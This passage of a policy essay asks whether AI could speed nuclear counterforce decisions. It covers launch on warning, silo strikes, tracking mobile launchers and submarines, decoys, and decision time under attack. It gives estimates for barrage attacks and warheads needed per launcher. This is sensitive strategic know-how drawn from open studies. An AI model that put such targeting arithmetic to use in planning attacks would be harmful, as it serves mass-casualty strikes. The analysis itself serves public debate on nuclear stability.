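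None of these judgements depends on how fast the United States can decide. The obstacle against Russia and China is that an attack would not reach some of their weapons, no matter how early it began.

Chambers and colleagues describe one way a lack of time could cause the United States to miss a chance to limit damage. A president receives signs that an enemy is preparing more nuclear strikes, but does not trust the assessment, or the proposed attack, enough to act before the enemy fires. AI might help by making the assessment more reliable, but a faster assessment would not help if the president trusted it no more than before.

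### Would the enemy launch on warning?

An attacker can rarely be sure what the other side will do, partly because some states deliberately keep their intentions unclear. In a directive on nuclear planning, which the National Security Archive published, President Reagan said that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". He also required planners to leave the Soviet Union with "strong uncertainty" about what the United States would do.

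Evidence on the Soviet Union is thin. Soviet officials at first thought their early-warning systems were too weak to support a quick launch. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had some ability to launch under attack, mainly because it had hardened some missiles against nearby explosions. Blair has argued that launch on warning later became central to the Soviet and then the Russian posture. Remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 are consistent with his view.

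Assessments of whether China has adopted launch on warning have changed in ten years. In 2016 Glaser and Fetter found specialists divided. Gregory Kulacki had concluded that China had already adopted it, while Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found Chinese experts still debating it. By late 2025 the Pentagon judged that China's newly loaded silos were "very likely intended to support" a counterstrike launched on early warning (Breaking Defense, 2025). Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, also sees a change of doctrine and thinks the new sensors and command chain are better evidence of it than the rising number of warheads.

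Building the capability to launch on warning does not commit China to using it. The United States has had that option since the late 1970s, and several administrations have had a policy of not relying on it. But an attacker has to plan for the possibility. In the two-hour example, cutting D from 15 minutes to 5 raises the share of missiles destroyed by 8.3 percentage points. If there is an even chance that the enemy launches on warning, and R is shorter than F, the expected gain halves to 4.2 points. The faster attacker would then destroy 35 percent of the force on average, with a 50 percent chance of destroying none.

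William Odom, a White House official, raised a related objection in 1979, when the American war plan had just gained an option to fire silo missiles while a Soviet attack was under way. He pointed out that these missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Any counterforce strike made in reply to an all-out attack has the same problem. It can still destroy weapons held in reserve, but a faster decision will not help it destroy missiles that have already been launched.

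### Is there any notice before a launch?

A faster decision can help an attacker that sees missiles being prepared for launch. In 2016 some sources believed that many of China's DF-5 silo missiles were kept unfuelled or without warheads in peacetime. If so, Glaser and Fetter observed, fuelling and arming them in a crisis would give the United States more opportunities to find and destroy them. Suppose, for illustration, that this work takes an hour and a satellite spots it at the start. If the attacker's weapons take 30 minutes to arrive, it has less than 30 minutes to assess the images and decide. A state that needs 40 minutes would strike too late, but AI that halved that time would let it strike before the missiles were ready.

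China's newer missiles can be launched with less warning. Crews take a long time to fuel and align the liquid-fuelled DF-5 (The EurAsian Times, 2026), while crews of the solid-fuelled DF-31-class missiles in the newly loaded silos can skip the fuelling. But the Federation of American Scientists reports that China is also more than doubling its number of DF-5 silos, to about 50.

A state may also raise the alert level of its whole force over several days, which gives its enemy notice. RAND estimated that 15 to 27 Chinese warheads would have survived an American counterforce strike in 2017 if China's force was on low alert, and 41 to 72 if it was on high alert (cited in Glaser and Fetter). An attacker therefore has a reason to strike early in a crisis, before the force is on high alert. Software might detect the preparations sooner, but leaders would still have to decide whether a war that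 might never become nuclear justified a nuclear first strike. That decision could easily take longer than all the processing.

### Can planning be the slow step?

Silos don't move, so staff can plan attacks on them years ahead. Chambers and colleagues expect that adapting a plan or writing a new one during a crisis would be difficult, especially for regional commands, which have had little practice in nuclear planning since the Cold War.

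In the model, AI helps most by shortening planning. General Cotton spoke of producing options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In the two-hour example, an attack that takes two hours to plan catches no missiles before they are fired, while one that takes two minutes to plan catches 73 percent, if nothing else adds to D. But this gain requires an attacker who knows where the silos are and has no suitable plan for attacking them, which seems unusual. It could happen late in a war, after some silos had fired their missiles and the attacker had lost or used some of its own weapons.

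Planning speed may matter more between salvos. Glaser and Fetter estimated the effect of attacking China's DF-5 silos, which then numbered about 20, with 40 single-warhead Minuteman missiles or 10 submarine-launched Tridents. The chance that no DF-5 survived was between 55 and 95 percent. It rose to 90 percent or more if the United States could detect which of its missiles had failed, then quickly reprogram and launch replacements.

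How much AI would help depends on when the attacker learns that a missile has failed. If a missile breaks down just after launch, a replacement can follow within minutes, and software that reassigns targets at once removes most of the delay. If the attacker learns of a miss only after impact, the replacement lands at least one full flight time after the first missile. In the two-hour example, the first salvo lands at minute 45. If the attacker takes 15 minutes to assess the damage and plan again, the second lands at minute 90. An enemy missile that survived the first salvo then has a 40 percent chance of still being in its silo. Cutting the 15 minutes to 5 raises that chance to 53 percent.

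Those percentages are too favorable to the attacker, because an enemy whose silos had just come under nuclear attack would probably not keep to its schedule. A second salvo also has to pass through the effects of the first. Odom warned that nuclear explosions and radiation could destroy American missiles arriving later, a problem planners call fratricide.

### The debate over damage limitation toward China

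Glaser and Fetter concluded that the United States should not try to keep its ability to limit damage in a nuclear war with China. They used a range to define limited damage. At the lower end, ten warheads fall on ten cities, which might be enough to bring down the country's economy and communications. At the upper end, an attack of 40 equivalent megatons, a measure that adjusts explosive power for the area it destroys, would kill about a fifth of the population. They doubted that reducing damage at levels above this range would be worth much.

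In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. Glaser and Fetter thought the United States could destroy the silo missiles, but that the trucks would probably survive if China dispersed them early in a crisis and operated them well. Allowing for launch failures, about 20 missiles would then head for the United States. American interceptors might stop half of them, or very few if China used decoys and attacked the radars. The United States could therefore keep the damage below the upper end of the range but not below the lower end.

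Glaser and Fetter also thought the capability would bring few benefits. American and Japanese conventional forces could already deter a large Chinese attack on Japan, and the United States could threaten limited nuclear retaliation without being able to disarm China. Taiwan was harder to defend, but they did not regard it as a vital American interest. They weighed these few benefits against the risk that China, fearing for its missiles, might fire some early, adopt launch on warning, or give field commanders authority to launch. The United States would in turn feel pressure to strike before China had dispersed its forces.

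Two critical letters and a rejoinder appeared the next year (Green, Long and colleagues 2017). Green and Long objected that Glaser and Fetter had considered China's countermeasures but not how the United States might respond to them. Better sensors might distinguish real missiles from decoys, and crews in the field would eventually have to rest, refuel and use their radios. Green and Long also doubted that China would adopt launch on warning, because authoritarian leaders fear unauthorised use. Soviet leaders, for example, had required three members of the high command to approve any launch.

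Their political argument was that a crisis between nuclear powers is a competition in taking risks. A state with some chance of limiting the damage will accept more risk than a state with none, and its opponent knows this. Even an unreliable ability to limit damage can therefore be useful.

Kroenig rejected the idea of a threshold, arguing that every reduction in damage has value because any president would want to save as many people as possible. He proposed that the United States keep its larger arsenal and its ability to limit damage, while accepting that China would always be able to retaliate to some extent.

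In their rejoinder, Glaser and Fetter granted that saving lives would matter even in a ruined country. But they argued that this benefit had to be multiplied by the very low probability of an all-out war, and that pursuing it would make such a war more likely. They also expected China, with its wealth and technology, to keep pace with American countermeasures. If it could not, it could turn to launch on warning, for which they saw "no easy U.S. countermeasure". In the race model, a faster decision would not counter launch on warning, because the United States would have to shorten F, for example by firing from closer, or lengthen R, such as by blinding China's sensors.

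They also estimated that even if the United States could retarget its missiles instantly, its entire force would destroy only 8 to 20 truck-mounted missile launchers in open desert, because the trucks could keep driving during the half-hour flight.

Neither side treated decision speed as the main issue. Green and Long did point to efforts to automate and combine sensor data to hunt for mobile missiles, but those efforts mostly concern finding targets.

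Events since 2016 have supported Glaser and Fetter's view of launch on warning. Both sides of the debate focused on truck-mounted missiles, but China has since built three fields with room for up to 320 silo missiles. The Pentagon has published the fields' location and layout, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hitting fixed targets quickly therefore matters more than it did then, and so does China's ability to launch its missiles before they are hit.

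The attacker also has more silos to destroy than before. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 warheads. The chance of destroying all 20 older silos was between 55 and 95 percent. For 100 of the new silos, if each were as vulnerable as the older ones, it would be between 5 and 77 percent. At two warheads per silo, attacking those 100 would take 200 Minuteman missiles, half of the 400 that the United States had planned to keep. If China filled all 320 silos, attacking them would take 640 warheads, many of which would have to come from submarines.

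The value of a faster decision in such a war depends partly on who is right about thresholds. Suppose that China has 100 silo missiles, fires them over two hours and does not launch on warning. Cutting D from 15 minutes to 5 reduces the number that escape from about 38 to 29. With 300-kiloton warheads, the force that escapes falls from about 17 equivalent megatons to 13. Both figures are well inside Glaser and Fetter's range, so the United States fails by their lower standard either way. On Kroenig's view, the faster decision may save several cities, but only if China keeps its missiles in their silos while American warheads are on the way.

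American work on AI may make that less likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found military researchers worried that American AI could help to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more dangerous risks with AI in their own nuclear systems. The United States could therefore face some of the drawbacks that Glaser and Fetter described even if its AI never helped to destroy an additional missile. If China came to rely more on launch on warning, a faster American decision would be less useful against the silos than it is today.

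## Can AI find mobile launchers and submarines soon enough for a weapon to reach them?

A truck or submarine carrying missiles can move, unlike a silo, so an attacker first has to find it. AI could help a lot with the search. But the target can keep moving while the weapon is on its way, so even a perfect sighting may be out of date when the weapon arrives.

### Why finding has been harder than deciding

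In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles from trucks that drove away after each launch. The American-led coalition made about 1,500 air strikes against the launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of them, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official survey of the air war, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of the objects they hit seem to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked like launchers to infrared and radar sensors. Commanders had already decided to attack any launcher their crews could find, so making decisions faster would have made little difference.

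Green and Long, the critics of Glaser and Fetter, consider the Scud hunt a poor guide to a nuclear crisis, because the stakes would be higher and intelligence agencies would have studied the enemy's missiles much more closely. Israel's attack on Iran in 2025 may be a better guide. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force, and prevented a barrage of 1,000 missiles. Iran's first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later waves contained only tens.

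Israel had prepared for years, infiltrating the Iranian military and smuggling attack drones into the country, so its success is better evidence of the value of patient intelligence work than of fast computing. It shows that a determined attacker can destroy many mobile launchers, although two-thirds of Iran's launchers survived even by Israel's count.

### What AI adds to the search

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that these conditions hold for about 30 percent of all hours over land. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can search for launchers in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar uses the satellite's motion to build a detailed picture of the ground, which can show a parked truck. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight change in frequency when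 a signal bounces off a moving object. If a truck stops, moving-target radar loses it, and the attacker has to find it again with synthetic aperture radar.

Radar satellites have become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 that each weigh 85 kg, cost $5 million to $10 million and can show details as small as 25 cm. Other satellites locate radio transmitters by comparing signals received at several points.

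These sensors produce far more data than analysts can examine. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and Fetter and Sankaran describe a later American research effort to search satellite images for signs that North Korea or others are preparing a launch. AI can also combine sources, for example by matching a radio signal to a vehicle in a radar image, and it can learn the routes that launchers usually take. Fetter and Sankaran's figures for satellite coverage do not support the claim in The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* that radar and optical satellites combined with AI can already provide constant, almost real-time surveillance of the whole world.

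Software that finds most launchers can still be of little use if it also raises many false alarms. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks. A program that recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers will flag 99 launchers and 999 ordinary trucks, so only about 9 percent of its alarms will be real.

The software may also be overconfident. The US Air Force trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. That test took place in 2021 or earlier, and AI has since become far better at interpreting images, but the shortage of examples has changed less. Loss notes that developers have few pictures of real launchers and a vast number of pictures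 of other vehicles, so a program can score well in training by almost never reporting a launcher. Developers can add artificial images of launchers, but the program may then mistake ordinary trucks for launchers because the trucks resemble those images.

Developers also can't count on correcting errors during a war. In 1991, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers made eleven software changes before the system worked against the missiles. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that a nuclear war would leave time for such changes.

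### How a sighting goes out of date

Suppose a satellite spots a launcher on open ground, and it can drive at 40 km/h in any direction. By the time the attacker's weapon arrives, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

A = πv²(D + F)²

where v is the launcher's speed and D + F is, as before, the time the attack takes. The last column of the table gives the length of road to search if the launcher has to stay on a single road and could have gone either way.

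| D (minutes) | F (minutes) | Furthest distance driven | Area to search | Length of road to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 26.7 km | 2,230 sq km | 53 km |
| 1 | 30 | 20.7 km | 1,340 sq km | 41 km |
| 0 | 30 | 20.0 km | 1,260 sq km | 40 km |
| 10 | 12 | 14.7 km | 680 sq km | 29 km |
| 1 | 12 | 8.7 km | 240 sq km | 17 km |
| 0 | 12 | 8.0 km | 200 sq km | 16 km |

With a 30-minute flight, cutting the decision time from 10 minutes to 1 shrinks the search area by 40 percent. With a 12-minute flight, the same cut shrinks it by 65 percent, because the decision takes up a larger share of the total time. Even an instant decision would leave 1,260 sq km to search with the 30-minute flight, about the area of Los Angeles.

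The crew may not know that a satellite has seen them, and if they stay parked, they remain at the centre of the circle. But an attacker who wants to be sure of hitting the launcher has to cover the whole circle, which is called a barrage attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 sq km. Ignoring the overlaps that a real pattern would need, the attacker needs about 79 warheads for one launcher with the slower decision and the 30-minute flight, and 47 with the faster decision. With the 12-minute flight, the faster decision reduces the number from 24 to 8.

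The faster decision saves more warheads per launcher with the slower weapon (32) than with the faster one (16), but the saving is less likely to matter because each launcher would still take 47 warheads. China had about 25 long-range missiles on trucks in 2016, so attacking them all would take nearly 1,200. With the faster weapon, it would take 8 per launcher, or about 200 in total, which the United States could spare. Fast processing therefore helps an attacker most when the weapon is also fast. However, a flight of about 12 minutes requires firing from a submarine less than 2,000 km away, and some launchers may be too far inland for that.

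The value of saving nine minutes varies more with other weapons. Fetter and Sankaran note that cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would take hours to reach strategic nuclear targets inside Russia or China. With a two-hour flight, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of more than 20,000 sq km, and saving nine minutes would shrink that area by only 13 percent. A drone circling overhead might need only one minute to strike. The same saving would then cut the area from about 170 sq km to 6, so its size would depend almost entirely on how quickly the attacker identified the target and decided to strike. But the attacker would need control of the air to use such a drone, and CSIS doubts the United States would have that over China.

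### If launchers keep to roads

On a single road, the distance to search grows in proportion to the time, while on open ground the area grows with the square of the time. Cutting D from 10 minutes to 1 therefore helps less on a road, where it shortens the distance to search by 23 percent with a 30-minute flight and by 41 percent with a 12-minute one. But the attacker needs far fewer warheads on a road than on open ground. If each warhead destroys a launcher anywhere along 6 km of road, then with a 30-minute flight, nine warheads cover the 53 km to search when D is 10 minutes, and seven cover the 41 km when D is 1 minute.

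Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that a barrage would take at least several warheads, and up to a dozen, for each launcher confined to one road. It would take at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or drive off them after a warning. Terrain and the launcher's ability to leave the road can therefore matter more than a few minutes of decision time.

A launcher can also drive slowly to avoid moving-target radar, which has trouble separating slow vehicles from the ground. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 detected cars moving at speeds as low as 8 km/h. But a launcher that kept below that speed for 31 minutes would cover only about 4 km, and the attacker would have about 54 sq km to search.

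### If tracking continues during the flight

The calculation so far assumes that the attacker sees the launcher only once. If satellites or drones kept following the launcher, and the attacker could send its new position to the missile in flight, the area to search would depend on the time between the last update and the explosion. Decision time would no longer affect that area, as long as the sensors did not lose the launcher.

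According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, such as a launcher's new position, because an enemy might block the signal or divert the warhead. A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about 10 minutes after launch, and they cannot steer after that. Even if the missile could receive updates until then, the launcher could move for the remaining 20 minutes of a 30-minute flight and end up anywhere in an area of about 560 sq km. To shrink that area much further, the attacker would need warheads that could receive updates and steer near the end of their flight.

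With such a weapon, AI would be useful mainly for tracking the launcher. The software would have to recognise the same truck each time the sensors detected it, even after it had passed through a tunnel or heavy traffic. If the software lost the truck for five minutes, the truck could be anywhere within an area of 35 sq km, perhaps among many similar vehicles.

Horowitz points out that an attacker planning a large strike must also know where launchers are across a whole country at the same moment, and that the launchers keep moving while the attacker passes those positions to its forces and fires.

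### Tracking launchers in North Korea

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press argue that technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They examine a fictional crisis in which American and allied forces search for North Korean launchers. They calculate that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that four drones outside its airspace and four inside could watch about 97 percent of the roads continuously.

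The drones are essential to this result. Fifty passes a day means one about every 29 minutes, which is long enough for a launcher moving at 40 km/h to drive 19 km. North Korea is an unusually favourable case for the attacker. China is about 80 times larger, and its air defences would make it much harder to keep drones overhead.

Loss objects that Lieber and Press count a launcher as found once a sensor has a view of it. A person or program must still recognise it as a launcher. Even if being in view were enough, 97 percent coverage would be too little for a disarming strike. Suppose North Korea has 30 launchers, each with an independent 97 percent chance of being in view, and the attacker destroys every launcher it sees. The chance of destroying all 30 is only 40 percent. For an attack meant to limit damage, the same coverage would be impressive, since on average only about one launcher would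 escape.

### Models of China's surviving force

The Chinese scholar Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled nuclear attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was far from assured in every case, and concluded that China needs very little certainty of retaliation to feel that it can deter an attack. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, called this approach "first strike uncertainty", meaning that China tries to ensure that an attacker can never be confident of destroying its whole force.

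CSIS applied Wu's model to the Chinese force of 2025 and to a possible force in 2035. In the model, China moves its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites in a crisis, and American sensors have several chances to detect them on the way. CSIS found that very few of the missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, when most are in garrisons whose locations the United States knows. On high alert, at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive in the 2030s, assuming that American surveillance continued to improve.

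That is fewer than RAND estimated for high alert in 2017, although China's force would be much larger. Such results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions. The CSIS study uses detection probabilities from Wu's 2020 article, and no one outside the governments concerned can check them. Even so, thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each would devastate American cities. CSIS also warns that an attack on this scale would use too many American warheads if the United States had to keep half its deployed arsenal for Russia.

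In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale considers a surprise peacetime attack the most technically feasible kind, because only a handful of submarines would be in unknown positions. Fetter and Sankaran worry that satellites able to detect launchers preparing to disperse could tempt an attacker to strike early in a crisis, even if the satellites could not track the launchers once they dispersed.

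### Could radar satellites follow every launcher?

Fetter and Sankaran summarise a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of several designs for an American network of radar satellites to track mobile missiles. The best design had 21 satellites. It could take detailed images of a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time, with an average wait of 7 minutes. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could watch for fairly fast-moving vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. The satellites would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to develop and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. Detailed images 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites.

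An average wait of 7 minutes would seriously delay an attacker who wanted an updated target position before launching, and faster image analysis would not shorten the wait.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied whether the proposed American system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that it could track them persistently if China took countermeasures, but concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by attacking a larger area.

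*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated how often satellite networks would detect launchers, modelled how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how an attacker might cover the areas where the launchers might be with weapons. MacDonald found that effective tracking would take 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and cost a few hundred billion dollars, and that a target state could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had.

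Cost now looks like a weaker objection than it did in 2021. Fetter and Sankaran roughly estimate that a small commercial radar satellite can survey about a hundredth of the area that one of the Budget Office's satellites could. Matching 21 of the Budget Office's satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, which would cost $10 billion to $21 billion at ICEYE's prices, excluding launch costs. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands of such small satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

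Countermeasures are a more lasting problem. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that earlier studies greatly underestimated the difficulty of tracking because they assumed that states would operate their launchers badly. According to MacDonald, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect mobile missiles today, and technical countermeasures could protect them in the near future.

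MacDonald's conclusion depends on states making those changes. Iran's losses in 2025 suggest that a state can leave many launchers exposed even after years of warning. CSIS likewise thinks China's mobile missiles will remain very vulnerable in peacetime unless China changes how it disperses them.

### Submarines are slower but much harder to find

A submarine moving quietly at 5 knots, about 9 km/h, travels less than 5 km in 31 minutes. If an attacker knew its exact position and needed that long to decide and deliver a weapon, the submarine could be anywhere within about 72 sq km, a small fraction of the area a truck could reach in that time. Delivery time matters less against such a slow target. The difficulty is finding the submarine in the first place and then keeping track of it.

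A search for a submarine might have to cover most of the world's oceans. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that a submarine whose missiles have a range of 10,000 km can operate in 296 million sq km of ocean and still reach its targets. Those who claim that technology will make submarines easy to detect cite several kinds of evidence.

Navies have traditionally found submarines by their sound. Chinese missile submarines are vulnerable because they are noisy. According to CSIS, China's Type 094 is two orders of magnitude noisier than its American and Russian counterparts. AI can look for faint patterns in recordings from underwater microphones. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme that aimed to build ocean datasets and train software to track submarines better than people can.

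A submarine also disturbs the surface of the sea. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 cm, which a radar satellite might detect when its beam is focused on one spot, but the operator would already have to know where to point it. When the radar scans large areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, so better software would not help the radar find it.

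Quantum magnetometers, very sensitive instruments that measure magnetic fields, might detect a submarine's metal hull. Fetter and Sankaran think they could be useful in narrow waters such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. Gravity sensors would be very hard to deceive, but their range would be a few hundred metres at most.

Most of these methods could at best show where a submarine was at a certain time. Suppose sensors in a strait detect a submarine heading out to sea and then lose it. At 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 222 km a day later, an area of about 155,000 sq km in open ocean. Saving nine minutes on the decision would shrink that area by about 1 percent.

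Keeping contact with a submarine means following it for weeks. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an underwater drone would need nuclear power to match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. A country could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each of its submarines. Horowitz adds that small drones have little room for batteries and sensors, that they would have to be quiet to avoid detection, and that communicating underwater is difficult. A drone that found a submarine might therefore be slow to report it. Sensors at narrow passages would face fewer of these problems, but Horowitz thinks too many would be needed without advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

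An enemy may be able to make a submarine less useful without tracking it. China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times. CSIS expects that in a crisis, American and allied forces would probably confine these submarines to protected waters near China. The submarines' newest missiles could not reach most of the United States from there.

### Does AI help the hider more than the seeker?

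Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that more sensors and better AI will not make nuclear forces easy to find. Lin (2025) sets out Geist's reasons in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a largely admiring review of the book.

One problem is that the data may be false, because an enemy can plant misleading reports and sensors can fail. To decide which data to trust, the side searching for launchers or submarines needs a theory about where the data are likely to be wrong. Collecting more data does not supply that theory, because the new data may be unreliable too.

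Another comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Each new sensor report can rule out some possible pictures of the battlefield, but a computer has to reconcile it with all the others. For example, ten trucks in one satellite image can be matched to ten in the next in about 3.6 million ways. Good algorithms find the best match between two images quickly, but no known exact method is fast in every case for three or more. Geist argues that the work needed for a complete picture can grow faster than computers improve, so the answer may come too late to use.

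Geist also expects the hider to respond, and thinks AI would help the hider most, because a state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does and can test decoys and camouflage against simulated attacks. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that a state could use AI to generate false radio traffic for hundreds of decoy transmitters per real one. They add that it could disguise launchers as ordinary vehicles, as the Soviet Union tried to do in the 1980s with a missile that would fit in a common type of lorry.

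Decoys can cancel the benefit of a faster decision. In the open-ground example with a 30-minute flight, cutting D from 10 minutes to 1 reduced the warheads needed for each launcher from 79 to 47. If the attacker could not tell decoys from launchers and had to attack both, two decoys for every three launchers would bring the number back to about 79 per launcher. With a 12-minute flight, cancelling the benefit would take nearly two decoys per launcher.

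Lin has reservations about Geist's argument from complexity. It applies to the worst possible battlefield, which a commander may never face. Approximate answers can also take much less computing and still be good enough, if the designers' assumptions about the problem are sound. This seems a serious weakness in Geist's case, because an attacker who wants to limit damage does not need a complete picture. Software that finds most of the launchers most of the time could be very valuable to that attacker. Complexity is a better argument against a disarming strike, which requires a much more complete picture.

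The argument from deception is stronger, though deception is also difficult. A decoy may have to fool radar, cameras and radio receivers at once, and the state using it does not know exactly what the enemy's sensors and software can do. Researchers have shown that tiny changes to an image can make a program misclassify it, and that a change designed to fool one program often fools others. Fetter and Sankaran infer that a capable state could defeat targeting software without knowing how it works. But in some of that research, the researchers could submit images to the program and see its answers. A state hiding its launchers would not get such feedback from an enemy's secret system, so it might not discover that its camouflage had failed until it was attacked.

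The seeker has a similar difficulty because states may keep their best countermeasures out of peacetime exercises, so its software may not be tested against them until a war. Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (FPRI, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that evolve together, which makes a permanent advantage for either side unlikely.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops that RAND held in 2017, where experts disagreed about whether AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear-security specialists, concluded that it could. Another, which included a prominent expert on using neural networks to create realistic fakes, thought states would be able to fool such a system. Participants in a later workshop preferred to attack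 the sensors and communications that the AI depended on.

Geist and Lohn warn that a tracking system that did not work could still be destabilising if others believed it did. They suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than an effective one. China, for example, relies on attackers being unsure that a first strike would succeed. Software that was wrong as often as the Air Force's program, and reported its results with as much confidence, could remove that doubt without finding the missiles.

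## Can AI give a leader under attack more time to decide?

A leader who wants to launch on warning can deliberate only in the minutes not taken up by the other steps. On Blair's timeline, an American president has about seven. A missile from a nearby submarine could leave less time. On 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre phoned Colonel William Odom at four in the morning to report a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The alarm was false, but the call made Odom wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

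In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for NTI, Hruby and Miller (2021) suggested that AI could give leaders more time to decide. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, called this idea "decision time expansion". Hruby and Miller put decision time in an attack by intercontinental missiles at about 15 minutes, roughly twice Blair's figure.

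Neither study measured how much time AI would save. Hruby and Miller mostly reasoned from what AI and nuclear systems can do, and McDonnell and colleagues drew on earlier writing and two one-day workshops with experts. In 2026, Horowitz still found too little evidence to judge how AI affects strategic stability.

### Where the extra minutes could come from

AI would save the most time before the enemy launches anything. Software could scan satellite images for unusual traffic around nuclear sites, or for signs that crews and equipment are dispersing, and alert analysts sooner. McDonnell and colleagues note that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, at least 36 hours passed between an American spy plane photographing Soviet forces in Cuba and analysts alerting senior officials. Cutting even an hour from a delay like that would save more time than a missile's whole flight takes.

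In their study for Congress, Chambers and colleagues call such notice "pre-tactical warning" and think improving it could add more decision time than improving the sensors that track missiles in flight. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routines of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice when something changed, but the United States has since let that ability decline. Software trained to recognize normal activity could help rebuild that ability. A mistaken alert at this stage also does fairly little harm, because it only prompts staff to start planning.

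Detecting launch preparations earlier may leave the state under observation with less time to decide. Hruby and Miller warn that a country with a small arsenal might adopt launch on warning, or plan to strike first, if it feared that others could detect its preparations. An American president might then gain hours of notice while a North Korean leader felt forced to decide in minutes.

Once missiles are in the air, AI could speed up the checks. Hruby and Miller suggest that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches from the same place. If satellites had already seen preparations at that site, the warning centre could alert the leader before radar confirmed the missile. This would save time mainly by letting deliberation start while the checks continued, but it would also create a risk that the leader would act before a correction arrived.

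Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was planning software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify missile threats. Agahi adds that AI could detect a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. These projects would probably improve accuracy more than speed.

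Preventing false alarms may be the right priority. Chambers and colleagues argue that the United States could concentrate on it because even perfect detection would add only "seconds or minutes" in a large attack. They make an exception for an attack aimed at the president, who could use extra minutes to escape. But they may undervalue extra minutes in general, since three more would be a large addition to Blair's seven.

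Speed and accuracy can also conflict. A hypersonic glider can turn in flight, so software predicts the target more reliably the longer it tracks the glider. But waiting for a better prediction leaves the leader less time to decide.

AI might also help prepare response options and brief the president. Hruby and Miller cite a RAND study that found ordinary programs and simulations could already produce response options quickly, so it is unclear how much AI would add. Chambers and colleagues favour a visual display to supplement the president's conference call. The display would need reliable data and would have to work wherever the president was.

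A quick answer from an AI system can still mislead a leader. In an example from McDonnell and colleagues, a leader asks a system whether there is evidence that an attack is "likely". The system answers yes because it treats any probability above 50 percent as likely, but the leader understands the answer to mean a higher probability. Clearing up this misunderstanding takes time, and the leader might not notice it.

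A leader may lose the time that AI saves if rivals also use AI. McDonnell and colleagues also describe "decision time compression", in which the United States, Russia and China each use AI to act faster, leaving one another less time to decide. For example, if a rival used AI to prepare and coordinate an attack with less visible activity, a leader could lose the hours gained from earlier warning.

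### Training without real attacks

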